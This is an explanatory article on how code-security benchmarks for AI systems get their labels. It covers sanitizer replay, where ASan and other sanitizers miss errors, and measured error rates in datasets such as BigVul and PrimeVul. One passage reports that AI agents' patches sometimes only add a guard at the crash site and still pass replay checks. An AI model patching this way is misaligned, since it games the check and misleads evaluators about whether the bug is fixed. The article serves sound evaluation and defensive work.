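# Using execution and sanitizers to build trustworthy ground truth for code evaluations

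## What a label on code asserts and how running the code can support it

A code evaluation tests how well an AI system works with software. Its builders collect tasks, such as a library with a known vulnerability (a bug that an attacker can exploit), give each task to the system, and compare the output with a recorded answer, called the label or ground truth. The score is the share of tasks on which the output agrees with the label. People rely on these scores. For example, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) cites CyberGym, a benchmark (a published set of tasks) on which language models went from finding under 20% of the vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. How to interpret that rise depends on the benchmark's roughly 1,500 labels and how its builders made them.

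It is easier to claim that a piece of code has a bug than to check the claim. Over six months of 2026, Anthropic found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities with its models, but its reviewers got through only about 6,000. *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Google paused its reward scheme for bugs in open-source software in October 2026 because it was receiving a growing number of automated reports, most of them invalid. An evaluation with thousands of tasks has the same problem, since nobody will read all the code behind it. An input that makes the program fail every time saves much of that reading, because a machine can rerun it and confirm the failure.

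### Five kinds of task

| Task | What the system produces | What the label asserts |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a bug | A verdict on a function or a program | This code is vulnerable, or it is not |
| Reproduce a bug | An input that makes the program fail | This program contains a certain bug, and a correct input sets off that bug |
| Patch a vulnerability | A change to the code | A correct change removes the bug and leaves the rest working |
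| Resolve an issue | A change that answers a written bug report or request | Certain tests fail on the old code and pass on correctly changed code |
| Write secure code | New code that fits a description | Correct code does the job and has no vulnerability |

In detection, the label says whether a function is vulnerable. PrimeVul, a dataset with about 7,000 vulnerable functions, records this verdict for each function before any model sees it. The other tasks have no complete list of right answers, because many inputs can trigger one bug and many changes can repair it. Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026), in *CyberGym-E2E*, a benchmark of 920 vulnerabilities that AI agents have to find, demonstrate and repair, concluded that grading patches by their similarity to the developers' own would reject most legitimate fixes. The label for such a task is therefore usually a reference solution plus an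 oracle, which is a procedure that decides whether a program's behaviour, or an answer, is right. A project's test suite is an oracle, and so is the rule "replay this input and reject the patch if the program still crashes". Such a label can be wrong in its recorded facts or in its procedure, and errors in the procedure are harder to notice.

### A missing four bytes in pjsip

The library pjsip, written in C, handles internet calls. Among other things it decodes messages in STUN, a protocol that helps a device behind a router find out its public address. A STUN message carries a series of attributes, and each attribute starts with a 4-byte header that gives its type and the length of the value that follows. Sijwali, Lakshmanan and colleagues (2026), in *RootSink*, a dataset of C and C++ crashes, open with a bug in this decoder. They give no catalogue number for it, but the code and the size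 of the fix match CVE-2022-23537, an entry in the public list of known vulnerabilities. Korsgaard (2023), in *package/libpjsip*, a message to a mailing list, reproduced the whole fix. The line that matters most is a length check:

```
before:  if (pdu_len < attr_val_len)
after:   if (pdu_len < attr_val_len + ATTR_HDR_LEN)
```

The variable `pdu_len` is the number of bytes left in the message, including the attribute's header, while `attr_val_len` is the length of the value without the header. When the condition is true, the decoder rejects the message. Suppose 20 bytes are left and the attribute declares a value of 20 bytes. With its 4-byte header, the attribute needs 24 bytes, but the old check compares 20 with 20 and accepts it. Three function calls deeper, a copy skips the header and reads 20 bytes where only 16 remain, so the last four are past the end of the buffer. In general, with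 *r* bytes left and a value of *v* bytes, the old check accepts every *v* ≤ *r*, but only *v* ≤ *r* − 4 is safe.

On an ordinary build, this over-read may well have no visible effect, since the program reads whatever four bytes come next in memory. To catch it, developers compile the program with a sanitizer, a set of checks that the compiler adds to report certain errors while the program runs. AddressSanitizer (ASan), which checks for bad memory addresses, would report this read and print the chain of function calls that led to it.

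Most of the vocabulary for labels fits onto this one bug:

- The proof of concept (PoC) is the input that triggers the bug, here a STUN message with a badly chosen length.
- The fuzz target, or harness, is a small program that passes one input to the code under test, here to the STUN decoder.
- The crash site is the place where the sanitizer reports the bad operation, here a read inside the copying function `pj_memcpy`.
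- The root cause is the earlier mistake that makes the bad operation possible, here the incomplete check in `pj_stun_msg_decode`.
- The fix commit is the recorded code change that removes the bug, here commit d8440f4 of 20 December 2022.

In many bugs, the program crashes somewhere other than the root cause. Sijwali and colleagues reproduced 1,954 crashes, and in half of them the developers' fix does not touch the file in which the program crashed. They also tested the pieces of each fix separately and found 1,162 places, each inside a known function, where one piece alone stopped the crash. Of those places, 234 were within five lines of the crash, 209 were elsewhere in the crashing function, 306 were in a function that had called it, directly or through others, and 413 were in functions that do not appear in the crash's call chain. That last group is the largest, and someone who reads only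 the crash report would not see the code in it.

### Four claims about the same bug

"The program crashes" is the easiest claim to support, since a single run can confirm it. But the claim covers only one build, one input and one sanitizer. The same source code and input may not crash when built without ASan.

The label "this function is vulnerable" needs more support than that run provides. The crash report for pjsip has `pj_memcpy` at the top, but `pj_memcpy` correctly copies as many bytes as its caller requests. A dataset that labelled the crashing function would mark correct code as faulty. Labelling whatever the fix commit changed works better here, because the only function with changes in its body is `pj_stun_msg_decode`. But the commit has eight hunks (blocks of neighbouring changed lines), and besides correcting the check, they change a constant, a loop condition and the memory layout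 of two data structures, and add a separate test of the packet's length. Sijwali and colleagues found that the hunk with the corrected check stops the crash by itself. This is good evidence that a repair can go there but weaker evidence that the mistake is there, since a hunk that merely protected the copy could also have stopped the crash.

The natural evidence for "this commit fixes it" is two-sided replay, which runs the same input on the versions before and after the commit and requires a failure only on the first. The result holds only for that input and that bug. Three days later, pjsip's developers fixed another heap buffer overflow in the same file, CVE-2022-23547, in the code that decodes error messages. (The heap is the memory that a program requests while it runs.) The version labeled "fixed" for the length check therefore still had a serious memory bug, and a different STUN message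 could presumably have crashed it.

"This patch is correct" is the hardest of the four to support, because it covers inputs that nobody has run. An AI system could leave the check unchanged and instead limit the length inside the function that makes the copy. The recorded message would no longer crash the program, so the patch would pass replay. But if a different message ends with the four-byte header of an integer attribute, and that header declares a four-byte value, the uncorrected check compares 4 with 4 and accepts it. The integer decoder then reads four bytes that the message does not contain, without going through the guarded line. A patch that rejects every STUN message would also pass replay, but it would break the library. Shi and colleagues found that a small fraction of real agent patches only add a guard at the crash site, and their benchmark still counts such a patch as a success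 if it passes every check.

A written record of the bug supports some of these claims much better than others. OSV's *PJSIP vulnerable to heap buffer overflow when decoding STUN message* (2022), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, gives a description, the affected releases, the fix commit and the changed function, but no crashing input. For the introducing commit, the change that first made the bug reachable, it has only a "0", which stands for the beginning of the project's history. Its weakness type is also doubtful, because the description is of a read past the end of a buffer, while the assigned type, CWE-122, is for writes. ASan prints "heap-buffer-overflow" for both, which is probably why the read was labeled an overflow. Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *ARVO*, attribute the missing inputs and build environments to the purpose of vulnerability databases,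 which is to show administrators which versions to update. Administrators don't need to make the program crash to do that.

### OSS-Fuzz, where most of the crashes come from

PJSIP's advisory *Heap buffer overflow when decoding STUN message* credits OSS-Fuzz with finding the bug, and OSS-Fuzz is also the indirect source of a large share of execution-based labels. It is a free service, run by Google since 2016, that fuzzes open-source software, meaning it runs programs on very many generated inputs to find ones that make them fail. Google's *Architecture* page describes the process. A maintainer or volunteer writes fuzz targets for a project and supplies the build configuration. Google's machines build the targets, usually with a sanitizer, and run them continuously. When a target fails, OSS-Fuzz files a report and notifies the project's owners, who fix the bug, and it checks periodically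 whether the failure is gone. The findings are useful for labels because each comes with a named build and sanitizer and a reproducer, which Google's *Glossary* defines as "a test input that causes a specific bug to reproduce". By May 2025, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* project page, the service had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs across 1,000 projects.

OSS-Fuzz's records were not meant to serve as ground truth. Mei and colleagues checked 10,440 of them and found wrong data, such as a wrong crash or a wrong fix, in 1,518 (14.5%). More than 300 bugs that OSS-Fuzz had marked as fixed were still present. The team's dataset, ARVO, packages 6,138 of the vulnerabilities so that anyone can rebuild the program and trigger the crash again. Both CyberGym and RootSink draw on it.

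The crashes are also an unrepresentative sample of bugs, because fuzzing finds bugs only in code that a fuzz target reaches. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes GStreamer, a media framework that OSS-Fuzz had fuzzed for seven years when a researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in it. GStreamer had two active fuzz targets, which together ran about 19% of its code, while the encryption library OpenSSL had 139 targets. A benchmark built from these crashes will mostly contain bugs in parsers for files and network messages.

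### The chain of evidence

A benchmark's builders have to establish five things before they can turn a crash into a label for scoring an AI system, and each depends on the ones before it.

1. The old version builds. Without a working copy of the faulty code there is nothing to run, and old code often no longer compiles.
2. The input crashes it, and the sanitizer's report shows where.
3. The same input runs cleanly after the fix. Silence is not enough here, because a program that never started also reports no error. Sijwali and colleagues call a run on a fuzz target clean only if the sanitizer reports nothing and the log shows that the program processed the input, and they require two such runs of the fixed version.
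4. The crash belongs to the target bug, the one that the task is about. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found some crash, removed it and kept the project's tests passing in 65.9% of tasks, but in only 22.2% did its patch also stop the crash on record.
5. The program still behaves correctly. For a patch this means that the bug is gone for other inputs too and that ordinary functions still work.

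Steps 2 to 4 rely mainly on sanitizers, which limits those steps to bugs that a sanitizer can report. A logic flaw, such as a missing password check, needs a different oracle from the start. The usual evidence for step 5 is the project's own tests, which are only as good as their coverage of the repaired code. Shi and colleagues had an AI agent find and set up such tests for each task, and a human expert then reviewed the results and rejected 26%.

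## Labels taken from commit messages, advisories and static analysis

A benchmark's builders can also label code without running it. With only the fix commit for the pjsip bug, anyone can mark the old `pj_stun_msg_decode` as vulnerable within a minute. This is a heuristic label, one inferred from text or code patterns. Research on machine learning for vulnerability detection mostly uses such labels. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) surveyed 81 papers on the subject from leading conferences and journals and found that 53 used at least one of three datasets labeled this way.

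### From a security fix to a labelled function

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Find commits that fix security bugs, either by searching commit messages for words such as "injection" or by following links from advisories and bug reports.
2. List every function that each commit changed.
3. Label the old version of each listed function vulnerable and the new version safe.
4. Label all other functions in the same files safe.

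The datasets differ mainly in how their builders look for fixes. For *Devign*, Zhou, Siow and colleagues (2019) ran a keyword search over the histories of four large C projects. Four security researchers then spent 600 hours sorting the matching commits into those that fix a vulnerability and those that don't, and each changed function got the same label as its commit. BigVul and CVEfixes start from CVE entries and follow the links to patches. For *DiverseVul*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2023) crawled two websites that track security issues. Discussions there sometimes link to the commit that caused a bug as well as the one that fixed it, so the team dropped links from comments containing "introduced" or "first included", and checked by hand every commit that changed ten or more functions. The dataset has 18,945 vulnerable and 330,492 supposedly safe functions from 797 projects.

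### Where the procedure goes wrong

Keyword searches for fixes also return commits that fix no vulnerability. *CleanVul* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a commit that removes an "attack peaceful towns validation check", which matched the keyword "attack" but changes a rule in a computer game. Links from vulnerability reports to commits can also be wrong. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (Croft, Babar and Kholoosi, 2023) found that most of BigVul's reports about Chromium, the project behind Google's browser, led to the wrong commits because Chromium's main repository is not on GitHub. Chromium supplies 36% of BigVul's vulnerable functions.

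Real fixes often come in tangled commits, which serve several purposes at once. One commit in ThingsBoard, a platform for managing connected devices, fixes a cross-site scripting flaw, which lets an attacker run scripts in other users' browsers. It also adds a test, corrects a licence notice and removes unused imports. In 4% of the DiverseVul labels that Chen and colleagues checked, the commit had changed only the white space in the labelled function.

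Other edits are part of the fix but change code that was not vulnerable. If a developer stops a buffer overflow by adding a parameter for the buffer's size to a function, the commit must also change every caller, and the procedure labels all the callers vulnerable. Risse and colleagues attribute 38% to 66% of the wrong labels they found, depending on the dataset, to changes like these. Some flaws also span more than one function, such as a race condition between two pieces of code that are harmless separately. These account for 10% of the DiverseVul functions that Chen and colleagues checked.

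The "safe" labels have a different weakness, since they rest only on the absence of a report. In pjsip, the procedure would mark the error-message decoder as safe three days before the developers fixed its overflow. Croft, Babar and Chen (2022), in *Noisy Label Learning for Security Defects*, estimated the size of this problem for 22 releases of Firefox. On average, a release had 20 reported vulnerabilities, 22 that nobody had marked as security bugs, and 61 that came to light only in later releases. The last figure is an undercount because the team could trace a bug back only if its fix changed or deleted old lines, which excludes fixes that only add a missing check.

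### How many of the "vulnerable" labels are right

Several teams have checked these labels by reading a random sample of functions labelled vulnerable. Chen and colleagues took 50 functions from DiverseVul and 50 from a pool of three older datasets, including BigVul and CVEfixes. For each function they read the code before and after the commit, the CVE description and the developers' discussion. They accepted a label only if the flaw was entirely within that function. Croft, Babar and Kholoosi read 70 functions per dataset, and Risse and colleagues read 100. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) read 50 for *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* and settled disagreements among three annotators by majority vote.

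| Dataset | Chen and colleagues | Croft and colleagues | Risse and colleagues | Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 25% | 54.3% | 39% | – |
| CVEfixes | 51.7% | – | – | – |
| DiverseVul | 60% | – | 65% | – |
| Devign | – | 80% | 47% | 24% |
| D2A | – | 28.6% | – | – |

The samples are small. The 25% for BigVul is 8 functions out of 32, which is compatible with a true share from about 13% to 42%. But even the most lenient check found nearly half of BigVul's vulnerable labels wrong.

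The figures for Devign are too far apart for chance to explain. Risse and colleagues suggest two reasons why their figure is so much lower than the 80% that Croft and colleagues reported. The first is that the earlier sample included functions labelled safe, whose labels are more often right. This looks like a misreading, because Croft and colleagues write that they checked only functions labelled vulnerable. The second is that the earlier team accepted functions that merely call a vulnerable one. This is correct, since they counted doubtful cases, such as callers, as right.

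That leniency explains only a bit less than half of the gap. Croft and colleagues rejected 3 of 70 functions as edits that only accommodate a fix, while Risse and colleagues rejected 19 of 100, a difference of about 15 percentage points. Risse and colleagues also traced 27 of their 100 functions to commits that fix no vulnerability, compared with 5 of 70 for Croft and colleagues, a larger difference of about 20 points. Croft and colleagues had checked whether the changed lines matched the commit's description, not whether an attacker could exploit the bug. Ding and colleagues, with the lowest figure, also found many commits that fix no vulnerability, and they rejected functions that contain only part of a flaw.

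Devign does badly under the stricter rules even though experts sorted its commits by hand. Zhou and colleagues asked the experts only to identify fixes of "potential vulnerabilities", and the experts spent 600 hours on 48,687 commits, or about 44 seconds each. Risse and colleagues spent more than 150 hours on 300 functions, or more than half an hour each.

### Whether a function alone can be labelled

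Even a correct label may be impossible to work out from the labeled function alone. TensorFlow Lite, a library that runs machine-learning models on small devices, had a function that divided by its argument `num_splits`, so the program crashed if the argument was zero (CVE-2021-29599). The same lines would have been harmless if every caller had ruled out zero. Similarly, in pjsip, `pj_stun_msg_decode` alone does not show what the deeper functions do with the length.

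Risse and colleagues argue that this is the normal case. Their samples contained 151 functions with a real vulnerability, and confirming each one required information from outside the function, usually what another function does or which arguments the callers pass. They then took 90 functions labelled safe and tried to invent a context that would make each one vulnerable, and they succeeded with 82.

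The experiment with safe functions proves less than it seems to, since an invented caller can break almost any C function that dereferences a pointer it receives. The result for vulnerable functions is harder to dismiss, because two researchers judged each function independently and agreed on 98% of them. A tool that directs human attention doesn't need certainty, since a reviewer would reasonably flag a division without a check for zero before reading every caller. But a benchmark with function-level labels scores a yes-or-no answer, and the correct answer for the same function can differ between programs.

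Models have still scored well on these datasets. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier using only the number of times each word occurs in a function. Its F1 score, which combines the share of a model's alarms that are right with the share of vulnerable functions it finds, was 86% on BigVul, where the best published system scored 96%. The classifier scored 62% on Devign, against 68% for the best system, but only 11% on DiverseVul, against 48%. A high score on BigVul is therefore poor evidence that a model can recognise a vulnerability.

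One option is to give the model the whole repository so that it can read the callers. Risse and colleagues also suggest asking for a test case that exploits the flaw, which changes the task from detecting the flaw to reproducing it.

### Labels from static analysers

Static analysers inspect code for likely bugs without running it. D2A ran one, Infer, on six open-source projects before and after each commit that seemed to fix a bug. If a warning disappeared with the commit, D2A labelled the function vulnerable, and it labelled functions with the remaining warnings safe. One advantage over labelling every changed function vulnerable is that the analyser points to a particular place in the code. Croft and colleagues found no D2A label in their sample that was wrong because of an edit that was unrelated to the fix or only accommodated it.

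They still judged only 20 of the 70 labels correct. Most of the commits were not security fixes, partly because the search treated words such as "memory" as signs of a security fix. Most of the warnings were false alarms, and over 97% of the warnings belong to the class the analyser rates as least reliable.

D2A also has far fewer distinct functions than its total of 1.3 million. Infer scanned the same code again at every commit, so each distinct function has 57 duplicates on average, and some copies have opposite labels. When Croft and colleagues removed the duplicates shared between the training and test data, a model's score fell from 0.77 to 0.14, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

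An older dataset, Draper, takes its labels directly from the warnings of three analysers. This makes the evaluation circular, because a model gains credit for repeating an analyser's false alarms and loses credit for finding a bug that all three missed.

### Repairs that run no code

The simplest way to keep unrelated changes out of the labels is to use only commits that change a single function, since these rarely contain anything except the fix. *Finetuning Large Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (Shestov, Levichev et al., 2024) applied this filter to Java commits, which left 1,334 functions, about half of them vulnerable.

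PrimeVul uses two rules to label functions as vulnerable. Ding and colleagues pooled BigVul, CVEfixes, DiverseVul and a fourth dataset, but left out Devign because so many of its commits were unrelated to security. The first rule labels a function as vulnerable if it is the only one that a security commit changed. The second uses bug descriptions in the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's annotated version of the CVE list. It labels a function as vulnerable if the description mentions the function, or if it mentions the file and the function is the only one the commit changed in that file. In a manual check, 86% of the labels from the first rule and 92% of those from the second were correct. SVEN, a dataset that experts labelled by hand, scored 94%, but it has only 803 vulnerable functions, while PrimeVul has 6,968.

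That is still far fewer than DiverseVul alone contributed to the pool. The rules exclude most bugs whose fixes involve several functions, so the remaining bugs are probably simpler than average. The rules also don't improve the "safe" labels, which PrimeVul assigns in the usual way.

Scores fell sharply on the new dataset, PrimeVul. StarCoder2, a 7-billion-parameter code model, had an F1 of 68% on BigVul. The model trained on BigVul scored 3% on PrimeVul, and training on PrimeVul raised that to 18%. Ding and colleagues also tested StarCoder2 on pairs of a vulnerable function and its repaired version, which shared at least 80% of their text. It classified both functions correctly in 2.3% of the pairs.

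Better labels are only one cause of the drop. In BigVul, 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions also occur in the training data. Ding and colleagues removed such copies from PrimeVul and tested only on code newer than the training data. Vulnerable functions make up only 3% of PrimeVul, compared with 6% of BigVul, and a lower share by itself tends to reduce F1. The models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, but the dataset is still in use. *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026) compares detection systems on PrimeVul's 5,480 pairs.

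PrimeVul's database rule does not cover the many fixes that have no CVE entry. For those, Li and colleagues used a language model as a filter. They collected 5.35 million commits from 127,063 repositories, and a keyword search reduced these to 43,029 changed functions. They removed test code by its file and function names, then gave the model each change with the commit message and the other functions in the commit. The model scored each change from 0 to 4 for how clearly it fixes a vulnerability.

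To check the filter, the team labelled 487 changes by hand. Before filtering, 28.7% of them were real vulnerability fixes. The share was 90.6% among changes with a score of at least 3, and 97.3% among those with a score of 4.

This accuracy comes with a large loss of coverage. If 28.7% of the 43,029 functions were genuine, there were about 12,300 of them, and the 8,198 functions with a score of 3 or more include about 7,400, or 60%. The missing 40% are probably not a random selection, because the filter keeps fixes that a language model identifies as security fixes. The resulting dataset may therefore be easier for other language models than the full range of bugs would be.

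### Where heuristic labels have the advantage

Heuristic labels can cover code that is hard to build or run. If 60% of DiverseVul's vulnerable labels are right, it has about 11,000 vulnerable functions, against ARVO's 6,138 reproducible vulnerabilities. The units are not quite the same, since one vulnerability can involve several functions, but DiverseVul is much easier to expand. Adding a project to it only requires downloading the project's commit history, while an execution-based dataset needs old compilers, old libraries and an input that still triggers the vulnerability.

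The programming language also matters less when labels come from commits. CleanVul's commits cover Java, Python, C, JavaScript, C# and C++, whereas RootSink's crashes all come from C and C++. About 60% of the changed functions in CleanVul are in Java.

These labels are most useful for bugs that never crash a program. Of DiverseVul's 7,514 fix commits, 747 fix bugs that expose information to people who should not see it. Others fix missing permission checks or SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query. No memory sanitizer would have reported the scripting vulnerability in ThingsBoard, but the first line of the commit message identifies it.

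## Choosing sanitizers: what each one detects and misses

If a replay ends without a sanitizer report, either the code ran correctly or the build lacked the check that would have caught the error. The log looks the same in both cases, so a benchmark's builders need to know what each sanitizer checks before they treat the lack of a report as evidence that the code ran correctly.

The choice of sanitizer affects which bugs enter the dataset. Weissberg, Imgrund and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reproduced 1,621 OSS-Fuzz crashes from 97 C and C++ projects. AddressSanitizer (ASan) had identified 62% of them. MemorySanitizer (MSan), which checks for uninitialized memory, had identified 31%, and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer (UBSan) the other 7%. A team that replayed all these inputs only in an ASan build could miss about 600 of the crashes.

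### How AddressSanitizer works

ASan has two parts. The compiler inserts a check before the program's reads and writes of memory, and a run-time library replaces `malloc` and `free`, the functions a C program uses to request and return memory. Both parts use shadow memory, a table that records which bytes the program may currently access (Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues, *AddressSanitizer*, 2012).

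One shadow byte covers eight bytes of program memory. One is enough because objects normally start at a multiple of eight, so the usable bytes in each group of eight come first and there are only nine cases to encode. A shadow value of 0 means that all eight bytes are usable, a value *k* from 1 to 7 means that only the first *k* are, and a negative value means that none are. The specific negative value indicates why, for example because the memory was freed or is in the gap next to a heap object.

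Before an access of one, two or four bytes at address `Addr`, the program runs this check:

```
k = the byte stored at (Addr >> 3) + Offset
report an error if k ≠ 0 and (Addr & 7) + size > k
```

The shift `>> 3` divides the address by eight and rounds down to give the group number. `Offset` is a per-platform constant, 2^44 on the 64-bit systems in the original paper. `Addr & 7` is the position of the first accessed byte within its group, from 0 to 7. For an eight-byte access the check is simpler, because any nonzero shadow value is an error.

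ASan detects overflows by surrounding each object with a redzone, a gap that correct code never touches, and poisoning it, or marking it as unusable in shadow memory. If a function declares `char a[10]`, the compiler places 32 poisoned bytes before the array and 54 after it. The shadow value for the first eight elements is 0. The value for the next eight bytes is 2, because only `a[8]` and `a[9]` belong to the array, and the groups after that have negative values.

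| Read of one byte | Position in group | Shadow value *k* | Position + size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `a[9]` | 1 | 2 | 2 | Allowed, since 2 is not greater than 2 |
| `a[10]` | 2 | 2 | 3 | Error, since 3 is greater than 2 |
| `a[16]` | 0 | negative | 1 | Error |
| `a[64]` | 0 | depends on what is stored there | 1 | Allowed if another object is there |

When the program frees a block, ASan also poisons the whole block and puts it in a quarantine, a queue that holds 256 MB by default. Until the block leaves the queue, `malloc` cannot reuse it, and ASan reports any access to it as a use after free. The report shows where the program allocated, freed and then accessed the block. In the first ten months of testing Chromium, ASan found roughly 300 bugs, of which 210 were uses after free and 73 were heap overflows.

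ASan stops the program at the first error and returns a non-zero exit code. LLVM's *AddressSanitizer*, the current manual for Clang's version, explains that later reports could be misleading once memory is corrupted. In a benchmark, stopping at the first error also means that an unrelated error early in the run can hide the target bug.

Serebryany and colleagues found that AddressSanitizer slowed a standard set of C and C++ programs by 73% on average and used 3.4 times the memory. They turned off the quarantine and the recording of call chains for this test, so the default settings are probably slower. LLVM's manual gives a typical slowdown of 2x. The slowdown matters for fuzzing, which needs many runs, but hardly at all for replaying one input that takes a second.

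Memory use is more likely to cause trouble in a labelling pipeline. One program in the test set grew from 17 MB to 371 MB. On 64-bit systems ASan also maps more than 16 terabytes of address space, most of which it never uses, so a limit on address space can stop the program before it reads its input. A pipeline that counts every abnormal exit as a crash would then record a bug that isn't there. Leak detection is on by default on Linux, so a fuzz target that doesn't free all its memory can fail on both the vulnerable and fixed versions. Two-sided replay would then reject a good label.

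### Errors that AddressSanitizer misses

ASan checks whether an address lies in usable memory. It does not check whether the program meant to go there, and most of its misses follow from this. The simplest case is an overflow inside a single object:

```
struct user { char name[8]; int admin; };
```

The array `name` has elements 0 to 7, so a write to `name[8]` changes the first byte of `admin`. ASan treats the structure as one 12-byte object, with shadow values 0 and 4. The one-byte write is at position 0 of the second 8-byte group, and 0 + 1 is not greater than 4, so ASan allows it, even though the write could turn an ordinary user into an administrator.

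Spare room in an allocation hides errors in the same way. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a case while building SecPRBench, the benchmark of security reviews presented in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* The bug, which has an OSS-Fuzz report, is in FreeType, a library that draws fonts. A debugger showed the code using an index beyond the points in the current character's shape. But the old version of FreeType had allocated more memory than the shape needed, so the access stayed inside the allocation and ASan reported nothing. A person had to decide the label from the debugger's output, the source code and the fix.

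ASan can likewise report the four-byte over-read in pjsip only if the buffer ends where the message ends. A fuzz target usually meets this condition because it passes a buffer of exactly the input's size. If an application instead received the message into a fixed 1,500-byte buffer, the decoder would still read four bytes too many, but ASan would not report it.

The sanitizer can also miss a large overflow, because the access can skip the redzone. If a program allocates 100 bytes and then writes to element 500, the write may land in a different live object. *TECH-ASAN* (Cao, Huang et al., 2025) gives redzone sizes of 16 to 2,048 bytes for heap objects, depending on the size of the object, and at least 32 bytes for stack and global objects. The sanitizer can therefore report a bug when an input causes a small overflow but miss the same bug when another input causes a large one. When an input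 fails to reproduce an overflow, it can be worth trying a smaller length before discarding the bug.

The quarantine has a similar limit. Serebryany and colleagues give the example of a program that frees a 1 MB block, allocates and frees 256 MB, and then requests 1 MB again. The large block pushes the small one out of the quarantine, so `malloc` may return the original memory for the new request. A write through the old pointer then changes data in the new allocation, and the sanitizer reports nothing. Long-running programs that allocate heavily, such as browsers, are more exposed to this than a small parser that handles one file and exits.

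A rarer miss comes directly from the formula. If the program reads four bytes starting at position 6 of an eight-byte object, the last two bytes, at positions 8 and 9, are outside the object. The shadow value for the group is 0, so the check ends before it compares anything. Serebryany and colleagues did not fix this because every remedy they considered would have slowed ordinary accesses.

Code compiled without ASan contains none of its checks. This often applies to system libraries and to libraries distributed only in compiled form. ASan partly compensates by replacing common C functions, such as `memcpy`, with versions that check their arguments. Cao and colleagues found that even in LLVM 20.1.0, released in 2025, ASan did not cover wide-character string functions such as `wcscpy`. Their variant, Tech-ASan, covers them. On the Juliet Test Suite, a public collection of small programs with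 known flaws, Tech-ASan missed 56 fewer cases than ASan with the same redzone setting. The wide-character functions probably account for a large part of the difference.

Tech-ASan also has about a third less overhead than ASan, but faster variants are often less accurate. Cao and colleagues found that GiantSan, another fast variant, misses some Juliet errors that ASan reports, and they write that FloatZone, also a fast variant, introduces false alarms. Replacing ASan with a faster variant can therefore change the labels.

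ASan also covers only memory that the CPU uses. *Hunting CUDA Bugs at Scale with cuFuzz* (Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis, 2026) shows a GPU program that checks `idx <= n` instead of `idx < n`. The GPU then accesses one element past the end of each array, and ASan does not detect the error. NVIDIA has separate tools for detecting bad addresses, data races and uninitialized memory on its GPUs. The bad-address tool would catch this bug, but only one of the tools can run at a time, and they reduce the number of inputs a fuzzer can try per second by 39%, 66% and 32% respectively.

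### Uninitialized memory, undefined behaviour, races and the kernel

**MSan** tracks which bits of memory the program has written, and when the program copies data, MSan copies that record too. According to LLVM's *MemorySanitizer*, it reports an error when the program acts on a value it never set, for example by branching on it or using it as a memory address. The typical slowdown is 3x, and an option that traces where the value came from slows the program by a further 1.5x to 2x, by LLVM's figures.

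MSan requires all of a program's code to be instrumented, including every library. If an uninstrumented library fills a buffer, MSan has no record of those writes and reports an error as soon as the program makes a decision based on the buffer. Mozilla warns its developers that MSan can easily produce false positives for this reason. Labels from MSan are therefore laborious to produce for programs with many dependencies, because the builders have to recompile each one. ASan, by contrast, misses real errors when a library is uninstrumented.

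**UBSan** checks for undefined behaviour, which means operations on which the C and C++ standards impose no requirements. Examples are adding two signed integers whose sum is too large for their type and shifting a number by more bits than it has. The compiler inserts a check before each such operation, which adds little run-time overhead.

The default settings of Clang's UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer can lead to wrong labels. According to LLVM's manual, *UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer*, most checks print an error and let the program continue. In the manual's first example, a program adds 1 to the largest possible `int`, prints "signed integer overflow", and exits with code 0. A pipeline that reads only exit codes would record that run as a success, so a real bug would seem impossible to reproduce and a patch that changes nothing would seem to work.

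Builders can avoid this with the compiler option `-fno-sanitize-recover`, which makes the program exit after the first report. Another option, `-fsanitize-trap`, also stops the program but prints no UBSan report, so a pipeline that searches the log for one will miss the error. Normal reports include a stack trace only if builders set `print_stacktrace=1`, and without it they have less to compare with the recorded crash.

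UBSan's coverage also depends on which checks are enabled. The usual option, `-fsanitize=undefined`, omits several, including the check for unsigned integer overflow and, in Clang, the check on C++ object types. Two teams can therefore both report using UBSan but have tested for different errors.

UBSan can detect some out-of-bounds writes that ASan misses. In the `user` structure above, the compiler knows that `name` has eight elements, so UBSan can report a direct write to `name[8]`. The check works only where the compiler can determine the array's size, so it doesn't work in a function that receives `name` as a plain pointer.

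**ThreadSanitizer (TSan)** detects data races, in which two threads access the same memory without coordination and at least one of them writes. It records recent accesses and the locks and signals that order them. Clang's manual gives a typical slowdown of 5x to 15x, the highest of the group. TSan can report a race only if the run includes both accesses, and thread timing varies between runs, so one run without a report is weak evidence that the code has no races.

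ASan is a poor substitute for TSan. It may detect a race that ends in an access to freed memory, but Serebryany and colleagues don't guarantee even that. SecPRBench includes a Firefox race (issue 1948111) in which a code change added repeated writes to the string holding the browser's language setting, while background threads could be reading it. Yang and colleagues had a recording of a browser run that went through the relevant code, but ASan reported nothing, so a pipeline that relied on it would have labelled the faulty version clean. They found the missing synchronization by comparing the source code with the later fix.

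**KASAN** applies ASan's method to the Linux kernel. It places redzones of 16 to 2,048 bytes around objects from the kernel's memory allocator, poisons freed objects and quarantines them to delay their reuse, according to slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference. The kernel's configuration help gives a slowdown of about 3x. Like ASan, KASAN can miss accesses that jump past a redzone and accesses to freed memory that has left the quarantine. By default it writes its report to the kernel log and lets the system continue, so the exit code of the program that triggered the bug doesn't show whether KASAN detected it.

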